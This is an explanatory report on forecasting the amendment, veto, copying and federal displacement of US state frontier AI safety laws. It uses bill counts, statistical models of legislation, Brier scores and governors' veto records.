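# Forecasting how the first frontier AI safety laws will be amended, vetoed or copied

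## The first frontier AI safety laws and the outcomes to be forecast

Frontier AI safety laws put duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models in order to prevent catastrophic harm, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes its developer's control. Three American states have enacted such laws, California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law, contains comparable rules for the largest models. The US Congress has not enacted an equivalent law, and its members are debating whether a federal law should override the state laws.

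These laws are young and legislators keep changing them. New York replaced almost the whole text of its law three months after the governor signed it. California's governor vetoed one bill and signed its successor exactly a year later. A company deciding how to comply, or a legislator in a fourth state deciding what to propose, has to forecast what will happen next. How accurate these forecasts can be depends on what the laws contain, how bills move through a legislature, and which outcome is being forecast.

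### What "frontier" means

All three state laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute in a public archive of AI legislation, contains these definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat them almost word for word.

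Only developers that pass the computing threshold have duties under these laws. They must report serious incidents and publish a basic description of each new model, even if their revenue is modest. Those that also pass the revenue threshold, the large frontier developers, have heavier duties, and the main penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to them.

The EU's AI Act sets lower thresholds. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Act's basic duties begin at 10^23 operations of training compute and its most burdensome ones at 10^25, and the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model directly. Using the research group Epoch AI's public estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On these estimates, a threshold of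 10^25 covers about six times as many models as one of 10^26, though the true counts are probably higher because developers seldom publish their training compute.

The state laws also target a narrow kind of harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

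### The shared core

The main duty is to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The three statutes leave the answers to the company but make them binding, and a large developer that departs from its framework faces the same maximum fine as one that publishes nothing. A company can therefore loosen its own obligations by revising the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such revisions would not appear in a count of bills and amendments.

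Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency. These include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside testing in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must send the agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York's final text has no such section. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) therefore lists only transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws. The fines are nearly the same in all three. The Illinois figures below come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate sent to the House.

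| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | within 24 hours | within 24 hours | within 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
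| Independent audit | no | no | every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Timeline

- June 2024, European Union. The AI Act becomes law. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail, including outside evaluation with some exceptions.

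- September 2024, California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train, put duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

- September 29, 2025, California. Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor, which drops the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

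- December 19, 2025, New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature pass agreed changes, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signs those changes on March 27, 2026.

- July 6, 2026, Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

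Newsom's veto message for SB 1047, which the blog thezvi reproduced in full, would have misled a forecaster about the bill he signed next. His main stated objection was that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, which suggested that his next bill would cover smaller models too. SB 53 instead kept the computing threshold and reserved its heavier duties for companies with $500 million in revenue, so it covered fewer companies and required less of them. The blogger argued in response to the veto that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill, and SB 53 fits that reading better than it fits the message.

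### How a bill becomes law, and where it can fail

A state bill starts in a committee of one legislative chamber. The chair can decline to schedule a hearing, and the committee can reject the bill, rewrite it or hold it until a deadline passes. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and the second chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence in California. A bill still pending when the legislative session ends fails.

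SB 53 shows how late a bill's text can change. It was introduced in the Senate on January 7, 2025, passed there on May 28 and passed the Assembly on September 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Assembly added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act to the bill on September 5, a week before its final vote, according to an official analysis, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate therefore had to vote again, and it approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A forecast based on the text the Senate passed in May would have assessed a draft that never became law.

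The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it or does nothing. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law in California and Illinois once the governor's deadline passes. The same is true in New York while the legislature is in session, but after final adjournment the bill dies. An Illinois governor can also return a bill with specific changes for the legislature to accept. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber in California and New York, and a three-fifths vote in each chamber in Illinois.

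New York's legislature often holds a finished bill for months before delivering it to the governor, and the two sides bargain in the meantime. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes came in a second bill, called a chapter amendment, which the Assembly passed on March 11, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It repealed and replaced the article that legislators had approved nine months earlier. Among many other changes, it substituted California's revenue test for the original test of $100 million in training costs, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After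 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes.

### Six outcomes

*Passage* means that both chambers approve the same text. A bill is enacted only when it becomes law, through the governor's signature, the lapse of the governor's deadline or an override. SB 1047 passed but was never enacted.

A *veto* is a governor's rejection of a bill that the legislature has passed, so a veto forecast is always conditional on passage.

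*Dilution before signing* is the removal or weakening of a bill's duties, coverage, penalties or deadlines before it reaches the governor. Whether a bill was diluted depends on which earlier version it is compared with. According to CSIS, SB 53 had no requirement for outside evaluators at first, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before final passage. That loss counts as dilution if the baseline is the July text, but not if it is the bill as Wiener introduced it.

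*Amendment after signing* covers later changes that tighten or loosen a law, up to complete replacement. In a related field, Colorado repealed and re-enacted its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). The RAISE Act is a borderline case, because the governor and legislature agreed on the changes before she signed it, but legislators passed them afterwards. The frontier laws also schedule reviews that could lead to amendments. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Agencies in New York and Illinois must send their legislatures any recommended updates from 2028 and 2029 respectively.

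*Copying* means that another state enacts the same law or a recognizable variant. Illinois is the obvious case. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that its law built on the California and New York laws, and Dunne calls the three laws "an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Similar wording does not prove that one state borrowed from another, because the same companies, academics and advocacy groups have worked on most of these texts.

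*Federal displacement*, finally, is federal law overriding or replacing state law, in whole or in part. A federal "ceiling" bars stricter state rules, while a "floor" lets them stand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to put the three state laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the field. The state laws already allow a milder form of displacement. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own. Illinois lets an equivalent federal regime stand in for its whole Act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. A federal law without audits might therefore satisfy the California and New York incident-reporting rules but leave the Illinois duties in place, unless Congress expressly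 overrode them.

### Base rates, reference classes and scores

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. All four American bills in the timeline reached a governor, and one was vetoed, so the base rate of vetoes is 25%.

That number depends heavily on the choice of class. A forecaster interested in the next Californian bill might count only California's bills and get 1 in 2, or 50%. Someone who added to the original class the broad AI law that Connecticut enacted in May 2026, which has a section on frontier developers, would get 1 in 5, or 20%. Arithmetic can't settle which class is right. With so few cases, a single further veto would also move the original figure from 25% to 40%. Much of the skill in forecasting legislation is finding a class that is large enough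 to give a stable rate and similar enough to be relevant.

Base rates for successive steps multiply. If a bill has a 40% chance of passing both chambers, and governors veto a quarter of similar bills that pass, its chance of enactment is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%, ignoring veto overrides.

The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a governor will sign a bill, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the governor signs it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the governor vetoes it. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

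A forecaster can get a good Brier score without any insight into particular bills. Someone who had given each of the four bills a 25% chance of a veto would have scored 0.0625 on each of the three that were signed and 0.5625 on the one that was vetoed, for an average of 0.1875. That beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, though the example is generous because the 25% comes from the same four cases. In general, always forecasting the true base rate *p* gives an average score of *p*(1 − *p*). For an event that happens 2% of the time, this is about 0.02, which looks excellent but requires only knowing that the event is rare. A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score from forecasting the base rate alone.

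### Why the wording of the question matters

Scoring a forecast also requires agreement on what happened. Forecast questions come with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no. Connecticut is an example of what can go wrong without them.

Connecticut's SB 5 is a 39-section law covering companion chatbots, automated hiring tools, social media and more, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that most states would have needed about six separate bills. One part of the law prohibits "frontier developers" from retaliating against whistleblowers, and LexBlog reports that the term means entities developing a "foundational model". California's law imposes the same duty, but this part of SB 5 omits that law's central requirement, a published safety framework.

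The answer to "Will at least four states have enacted a frontier AI law by the end of 2026?" depends on which laws count. If any statute that places a duty on frontier developers counts, Connecticut's is included, and the total reached four when Illinois signed its law in July. If the law must require a safety framework, the total is three. If no other state enacts one by the deadline, an 80% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 under the first definition and 0.64 under the second, even though the laws are the same.

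Smaller details can also change the answer. Davis Polk dates the Connecticut governor's signature to May 27 and Wiley dates it to May 29, so a question asking whether the governor would sign by May 28 would have had two defensible answers. CSIS gives the ordinary reporting time in Illinois as 15 days, while the enacted text sets 72 hours. Good criteria therefore refer to the official text. A usable version of the question might be: "By December 31, 2027, will a state other than California, New York and Illinois have enacted a statute that requires developers of models above a stated computing threshold to publish a safety framework?" This wording still requires judgment, since a state could require companies to file the framework confidentially with an agency and publish only a summary.

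## Bill counts: how often bills become law

Most bills fail in most American legislatures, but the failure rate varies widely. Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (about 3.6%) became law. The count leaves out resolutions, most of which have no legal force.

State legislatures enact a much larger share. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) counts over 100,000 state bills a year, with over 30% becoming law on average. All three authors worked for FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data. FiscalNote's *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) gives rates from 1.1% in Minnesota to 69.7% in Colorado, excluding Arkansas, which held a budget-only session. The table below shows the report's figures for the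 three states with frontier AI safety laws and the two in which CSIS found similar bills.

| State | Bills introduced in 2025 | Enacted by August 17, 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2,247 | 777 | 34.6% |
| New York | 16,078 | 1,428 | 8.9% |
| Illinois | 5,930 | 494 | 8.3% |
| Michigan | 2,210 | 97 | 4.4% |
| Massachusetts | 9,957 | 178 | 1.8% |

California, Michigan and Massachusetts were still in session on that date, so their rates could rise. Even so, a forecaster who knew only a bill's state would consider a California bill about four times as likely to become law as a New York bill.

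### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap between California's and New York's enactment rates comes from the number of bills filed, since the two states make about the same number of laws. New York's governor approved 714 bills in 2025, according to the New York Public Interest Research Group's annual *Tale of the Tape* (2026). That is exactly half of the 1,428 enactments in the table, probably because New York legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers as companion bills, and FiscalNote appears to have counted both copies as enacted. The RAISE Act was one such pair, AB 6453 and SB 6953. If only one copy of each pair counts as enacted, New York's rate drops from 8.9% to 4.4%.

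Reintroduction lowers the rate in a similar way, because legislators file the same idea repeatedly and every failed attempt enters the denominator. Nay found 296 bills with the Affordable Care Act's name in their titles, not counting the 2010 health insurance law itself, and all of them failed. Other bills count as failures because Congress moves their contents into a different bill, which happens often with tax legislation.

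Routine bills push the rate up. Arkansas enacted 96.7% of its 2026 bills because nearly all of them were spending measures that had to pass. Eidelman and colleagues found that the phrases that best predicted success in New York's Senate included budget language and "memorial highway", which marks bills that name a road after someone. These bills have little in common with a safety law that large companies oppose.

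Two-year sessions also make bills harder to count, because a bill introduced in the first year can pass in the second. FiscalNote follows the bills of 2025 into 2026, whereas a count that stopped in December 2025 would have treated live bills as dead. Governors add a further delay. After the November 2026 election, New York's governor still had 388 bills to act on, according to NYPIRG. Other bills arrive too late for legislators to realistically consider them. S10731, a bill to amend the RAISE Act, went to a Senate committee on October 28, 2026, and LegiScan lists it as still at the introduction stage when the session closed. It still counts as a failed attempt to amend a frontier law.

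### Counting AI bills

The choice of which bills to include matters even more for AI. Four counts for 2025 illustrate the range. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, covers bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It leaves out bills that merely mention AI, changes to criminal law, and subjects such as elections and housing. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers anything related to AI, including bans on deepfakes. The other two counts come from a press release by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition (2025) and from the trade publication PYMNTS (2025).

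| Tracker | AI bills in 2025 | Counted as enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 (to late October) | about 12% |
| PYMNTS | roughly 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |

The rates look close, but the lowest needs correcting both up and down. Gluck and colleagues counted a bill as "enacted" once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not yet acted. Their supplement shows that governors had signed only 11 of these 20 bills by the time of publication in October 2025. The other nine, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were awaiting a decision. California's governor then vetoed at least one of them, the LEAD for Kids Act (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026), so at most 19 of the 20 became law.

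The denominator of 210 includes about 50 bills that put no obligations on industry, while the 20 successes exclude such bills. Leaving them out gives 20 out of about 160, or roughly 12.5%. The widely quoted 9% therefore understates the passage rate for bills that regulate companies, though it is higher than the share of bills that had been signed at the time.

Bill counts can vary greatly with the definition of an AI bill. According to CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado's AI legislation, the state had considered 108 AI-related bills, but AI was the main subject of only 38. Of those 38, 13 became law, a rate of 34%, even though nine of the 38 were from a session still under way. Dividing the 13 laws by all 108 bills would give a meaningless 12%. Counts of enacted laws also differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's later compilation, *From Proposal to Passage*, lists 27 state AI laws for 2023 to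 2025, while MultiState lists 243 for 2024 and 2025 alone.

MultiState's figures, which use one method throughout, show that a smaller share of AI bills became law as legislators introduced more of them. Legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, or 15.6%. In 2025 the number of bills almost doubled, but the number of laws rose by less than half, to 144. Only 28 of those 144 laws put specific mandates on private AI developers or deployers. The largest group, 67 laws, dealt with deepfakes.

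Engine, which represents startups, reported more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states for 2026. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by July 1. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which he directs, had recorded 121 by July 1, 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. If 2026 follows the same pattern, it will end with about 143 laws, a little under 10% of the bills. This estimate combines counts from different organizations and dates and assumes that states still in session will act as they did in 2025, so the percentage could be off by a few points.

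*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association, reports that nearly every state with an active 2026 session introduced an AI bill. Forecasting whether a state will consider one has therefore become almost pointless, and the type of bill matters more. CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025), from researchers at New York University, reports that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" AI bills failed that year. By July 2026, legislators had enacted 14 of that year's more than 100 bills on companion chatbots.

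Frontier bills have become law at a higher rate, but there have been few of them. The category shares that Gluck and colleagues published imply six or seven bills on frontier or foundation models in 2025, of which California's and New York's became law. Babwah Brennen describes "a handful" of similar bills in 2026, of which Illinois's became law. If a handful means five, three of about a dozen bills became law, or roughly one in four. That is more than double the rate for AI bills in general, but one more success or failure would move it by several percentage points. All three laws came from states with Democratic governors and legislatures.

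### From introduction to the governor's desk

The share of introduced bills that become law soon understates the chances of a bill that keeps advancing, because many other bills drop out at each vote. In New York's 2023–24 session, the most recent one on which the governor has finished acting, legislators introduced 17,751 bills, according to NYPIRG's yearly totals. The Senate passed 3,327 and the Assembly 1,986. Of these, 1,701 passed both chambers, so 3,612 passed at least one. The governor signed 1,453 and vetoed 244.

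| Stage | Bills | Share of previous stage | Chance of becoming law from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 17,751 | | 8% |
| Passed at least one chamber | 3,612 | 20% | 40% |
| Passed both chambers | 1,701 | 47% | 85% |
| Signed | 1,453 | 85% | |

The 40% is probably somewhat low because some bills are counted twice. A New York bill that passes one chamber and stalls in the other must pass again the following year, and it then appears in both years' totals. S 1169, a broad bill on high-risk AI systems, passed the Senate in 2025, stalled in the Assembly, and passed the Senate again in 2026.

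Senate passage is much weaker evidence than Assembly passage that a bill will become law. Of the votes to pass bills that then went no further, 1,626 were in the Senate and only 285 in the Assembly. In 2026 the Senate cast 44% of its successful votes on bills in June, a month with four scheduled session days, so a bill that had not moved by the end of April could well still pass.

In Eidelman and colleagues' data, only 13% of federal bills reached the floor, compared with an average of 41% in the states. Combined with Nay's figure of 3.7% becoming law, this suggests that about one in four federal bills that reach the floor are enacted. The corresponding state averages suggest about three in four. The periods and methods do not match exactly, but the difference is too large for that to explain. A vote in one chamber of Congress is therefore much weaker evidence that a bill will become law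 than a vote in one chamber of a typical state legislature.

### Nay's model of Congress

A statistical model is meant to improve on the base rate by using information about each bill. Nay's model starts with the bill's text. It uses word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers to predict a missing word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Nay trained one such language model on bills that became law and another on bills that failed.

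For a new bill, the program calculates how probable each sentence is under each model, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two results with the chamber's past enactment rate. If the past rate is 4% and a sentence is ten times as probable under the model trained on successful bills as under the other, the odds of enactment rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of about 29%. The bill's text score is the average of these probabilities over all its sentences, and the title gets its own score.

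The model adds these scores to a list of facts about the bill's context: the sponsor's party, years in Congress and position on the committee, the number of cosponsors, the subject, the length and the month of introduction. Three standard methods each use the list to produce a probability. Two combine many decision trees, and the third is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables. A final regression uses past data to set the weight given to each method's probability.

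Nay tested the model as a forecaster would have used it, by training it on earlier Congresses and forecasting every bill in the next one. He repeated this for seven Congresses, once with each bill as introduced and once with its latest version. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were as follows.

| Information used | Bill as introduced | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past enactment rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
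| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

The base-rate score is close to *p*(1 − *p*) for a rate of 3.7%, as expected. The full model cut that score by about 17% at introduction and by 40% with the latest version. The text alone did not improve on it at introduction. Given one bill that became law and one that failed, the full model ranked the one that became law higher 85% of the time at introduction and 96% with the latest version.

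The second set of results, however, makes the model look better at forecasting than it is. For 87% of bills, the latest version was the original because the bill had not advanced. A revised text is therefore a sign that a bill has advanced, and for a successful bill the latest version may be the text Congress passed, which a forecaster halfway through a session doesn't have. The figures for bills as introduced are a better measure of how well the model forecasts.

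At introduction, a bill's text and the share of the chamber held by its sponsor's party had similarly strong positive effects on its chances of becoming law. A long-serving sponsor also helped. Taxation and foreign trade were the least promising subjects. House bills became law more often than Senate bills, 4.3% against 2.5%, but once Nay controlled for the other variables, starting in the House lowered a bill's chances. A forecaster who accounted for those variables and then also raised the odds for House bills would have counted the same advantages twice. Nay warns that none of these effects is causal. For example, House climate bills that became law tended to use the word "impacts" and failed ones "warming", but changing the word wouldn't necessarily save a bill.

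### The state model

Eidelman and colleagues tried to predict whether a bill would receive "floor action", meaning that it passed its first chamber or at least got a recorded vote there. This is easier to predict than enactment. They gathered about a million bills from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Because procedures differ so much, they built separate models for each chamber of each state.

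The inputs were all available at or soon after introduction. They included the bill's sponsor and the sponsor's party, the committee that received the bill, whether the sponsor sat on that committee, and how often the committee sent bills to the floor. They also included a score for each legislator's past success in moving bills. The only text was the official title and description, which average 17 and 18 words. As in Nay's work, a fourth method was trained to combine the other three.

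They measured accuracy, the share of bills for which the model's yes or no was right, by cross-validation. This divides the bills into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, in rotation. Always guessing the more common outcome in each chamber was right 68% of the time. The model did better with each kind of information:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 73% |
| Sponsor only | 76% |
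| Committee and basic bill facts | 81% |
| Sponsor, committee and bill facts | 85% |
| All of these plus text | 86% |
| All of these plus later events, such as amendments and committee votes | 94% |

Knowing where a bill had gone in the legislature improved predictions more than knowing its subject. Adding the text to the other information gained only about one point, though a system that read full bills might gain more. The test is also easier than Nay's, because the method doesn't ensure that the training bills are earlier than the test bills, and two companion bills with the same title can be split between the training and test sets. Accuracy on future sessions would probably be lower.

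The useful variables differed by state, so a rule of thumb learned in one state may fail in another. Among sponsor variables, the past record of a bill's most successful main sponsor ranked near the top in California, while the number of sponsors and whether they belonged to the majority party ranked near the top in Illinois. None of these ranked near the top in New York. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the strongest signals in Virginia and Missouri but nearly useless in Wisconsin and Minnesota.

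### What such models can do for a frontier bill

Nay's own tests include two prominent bills. Using their text as introduced, the model gave the 2009 economic stimulus a 52% chance of becoming law and the Affordable Care Act 23%, against a base rate of 5%. It also gave 96% of the failed bills to amend or repeal the Affordable Care Act a chance below the base rate. These results are encouraging because the base rate alone would have given every bill the same chance.

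The 23% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was forecasting the fate of H.R. 3590 as introduced, a short measure on housing tax rules for service members. The Senate later used that bill number for the 906-page Affordable Care Act. California's SB 53 raises the same problem on a smaller scale because of a late addition in the Assembly.

California's two frontier bills show a further limit of these models. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same subject and the same lead author, a Democrat in a chamber with a Democratic majority. A model that relies on sponsor, committee and title would have given them similar chances of reaching the floor, and both did pass. The governor then vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The state model predicts only whether a bill reaches the floor, and Nay's has no variable for a president's or governor's view of a bill. Neither includes lobbying by the companies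 affected, a threat of federal preemption or a bargain over amendments. Newer language models can take in news of that kind, though whether they forecast well is a separate question.

More data would not easily fix this. With only about a dozen frontier bills to learn from, a model has to rely on bills about other subjects, and its good average score comes mostly from the thousands of obscure bills that were never going to pass. In practice, these systems are useful for sorting 1,500 AI bills down to the few dozen with a well-placed sponsor and a committee that sends bills to the floor, which a person can then read.

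## Veto records: how often governors reject bills

Governors sign most bills that reach them, but veto rates vary widely by state. California's governor has recently vetoed about one bill in seven, New York's about one in six or seven, and Illinois's about one in a hundred. Governors have vetoed a much higher share of the AI bills that the technology industry fought hard.

### California

Gavin Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025, or 14.0%, according to *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* by Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who keeps detailed statistics on the legislature. The 2026 row below uses figures from the Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026). The student newspaper describes them as totals for Newsom's "term", but they add up to 1,160 bills, the same number that CalMatters' *What bills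 did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) counts for that year alone.

| Year | Bills reaching Newsom | Vetoed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 1,160 | 120 | 10.3% |

Veto rates in governors' final years are too mixed to justify adjusting a forecast, even though a departing governor no longer needs the legislature's goodwill and might be expected to veto more. Jerry Brown vetoed about one bill in six in 2018, his last year, which was his highest rate since he returned to office in 2011. But Arnold Schwarzenegger's rate peaked in 2008, two years before he left, and Newsom's rate in his final year was his second-lowest.

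Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will have no veto record as governor, so forecasts for California's next frontier bill have to rely on earlier governors' veto rates. *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (Micheli, 2025) reports an average of 17.4% over 42 years, with the four governors before Newsom ranging from 13.7% (Brown) to 26.5% (Schwarzenegger). Knowing the new governor's party would not narrow this range much. Pete Wilson, a Republican who faced a mostly Democratic legislature, vetoed 17% of bills, while Gray Davis, a Democrat whose party controlled both chambers, vetoed 18%.

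The veto rate also depends on when a bill reaches the governor. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported that Newsom vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned in 2024, or about 18%. This implies that he vetoed about six of the 200 or so bills he had acted on earlier, or 3%. SB 1047 and SB 53 both reached him at the end of the session, so the higher rate is the better starting point for similar bills.

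Accounting for cost lowers the estimated veto rate for a frontier bill, because a law that makes AI companies publish documents costs the state little. According to LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto. Why don't they?*, Micheli attributes 30% of the 2024 vetoes to budget concerns, 27% to policy disagreements and 22% to bills that Newsom considered unnecessary or an intrusion on other agencies. Removing the roughly 57 budget vetoes leaves 132 vetoes among 1,149 bills, or about 11.5%.

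California's legislature almost never overrides a governor's veto. It last did so in 1979, on a bill that barred banks from selling insurance. Micheli's totals imply that governors vetoed nearly 6,900 bills from 1991 to 2024 without an override. Lack of votes does not explain this, since LAist reports that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers with the two-thirds majority an override requires. SB 1047 was not among them, because it fell short of the 54 Assembly votes needed.

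Legislators have reasons not to override a veto. The political scientist Dan Schnur told LAist that an overridden governor is likely to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted for the override. His colleague Thad Kousser said some legislators are happy to have the governor veto a bill they did not want to vote against. Forecasters can treat a California veto as final for that session.

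### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills (16.4%) that New York's legislature passed in 2025, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). In 2022 she vetoed 166 of 1,010, also 16.4%. Her rate for the 2023–24 session was about 14%.

A veto rate leaves out the bills that New York's governor signs only after negotiating amendments. New York Focus counts 228 bills that Hochul either vetoed or signed with such amendments, which means that she signed 88 with amendments, about one in ten of the bills she acted on. The RAISE Act became law this way. For the next New York frontier bill, the 2025 record suggests about a 16% chance of a veto, a 10% chance of a signature with amendments and a 73% chance of a signature on the text as passed. The 10% figure is surely too low for a bill that large companies oppose.

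Overrides are as rare in Albany as in Sacramento. New York Focus calls them "unheard of", even for the 60 or so unanimously passed bills that Hochul vetoed in 2025. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) adds that Democrats no longer hold the two-thirds of Senate seats needed to override her on their own.

Hochul won re-election in November 2026 (Lewis, 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*), so her record remains relevant, and one case bears directly on amendments to frontier laws. In 2023 she signed a law that made limited liability companies disclose their true owners, with definitions tied to a similar federal law. The Trump administration then narrowed the federal rules to foreign companies, and New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to keep the state law's original scope. Hochul vetoed it, objecting that it would impose a mandate "not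 required under federal law". Her signature on the 2023 law would have been a poor guide to whether she would defend it once federal policy changed.

### Illinois and the amendatory veto

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker almost never vetoes a bill. In 2025 he issued two vetoes and one amendatory veto on the 436 bills from the spring session, according to ICCTA's *Illinois Capitol Update* (2025), a newsletter for community college trustees. Capitol News Illinois reports seven vetoes and one amendatory veto among 599 bills from another spring session, or 1.3% in total. Illinois Policy's *Pritzker vetoes 5th lowest of 16 Democrat-controlled states* puts his average since 2019 at 0.83%. Illinois Policy, a free-market advocacy group, criticizes Pritzker as a "rubber stamp", but its figure is consistent with the other two.

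One-party control can't fully explain Pritzker's low veto rate, because Democrats also control California and New Mexico, whose governors vetoed 13% and 18% of bills in 2025 by the same group's count. More likely, Illinois legislators settle their differences with Pritzker before they pass a bill. If so, his veto rate is a poor measure of how much he changes bills, and forecasters should look for his influence in the amendments made before final passage.

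The amendatory veto lets an Illinois governor propose changes to a bill that has already passed. Under the state constitution, the governor returns the bill with specific recommendations to the chamber where it began (FindLaw, *Constitution of the State of Illinois Art. IV, § 9. Veto Procedure*). If a majority of the members elected to each chamber accept the recommendations, the bill goes back to the governor and becomes law once the governor certifies that the new text matches them. Legislators can instead keep their own text by overriding the governor with the votes of three-fifths of each chamber. If they do neither, the bill dies (NPR Illinois, 2003).

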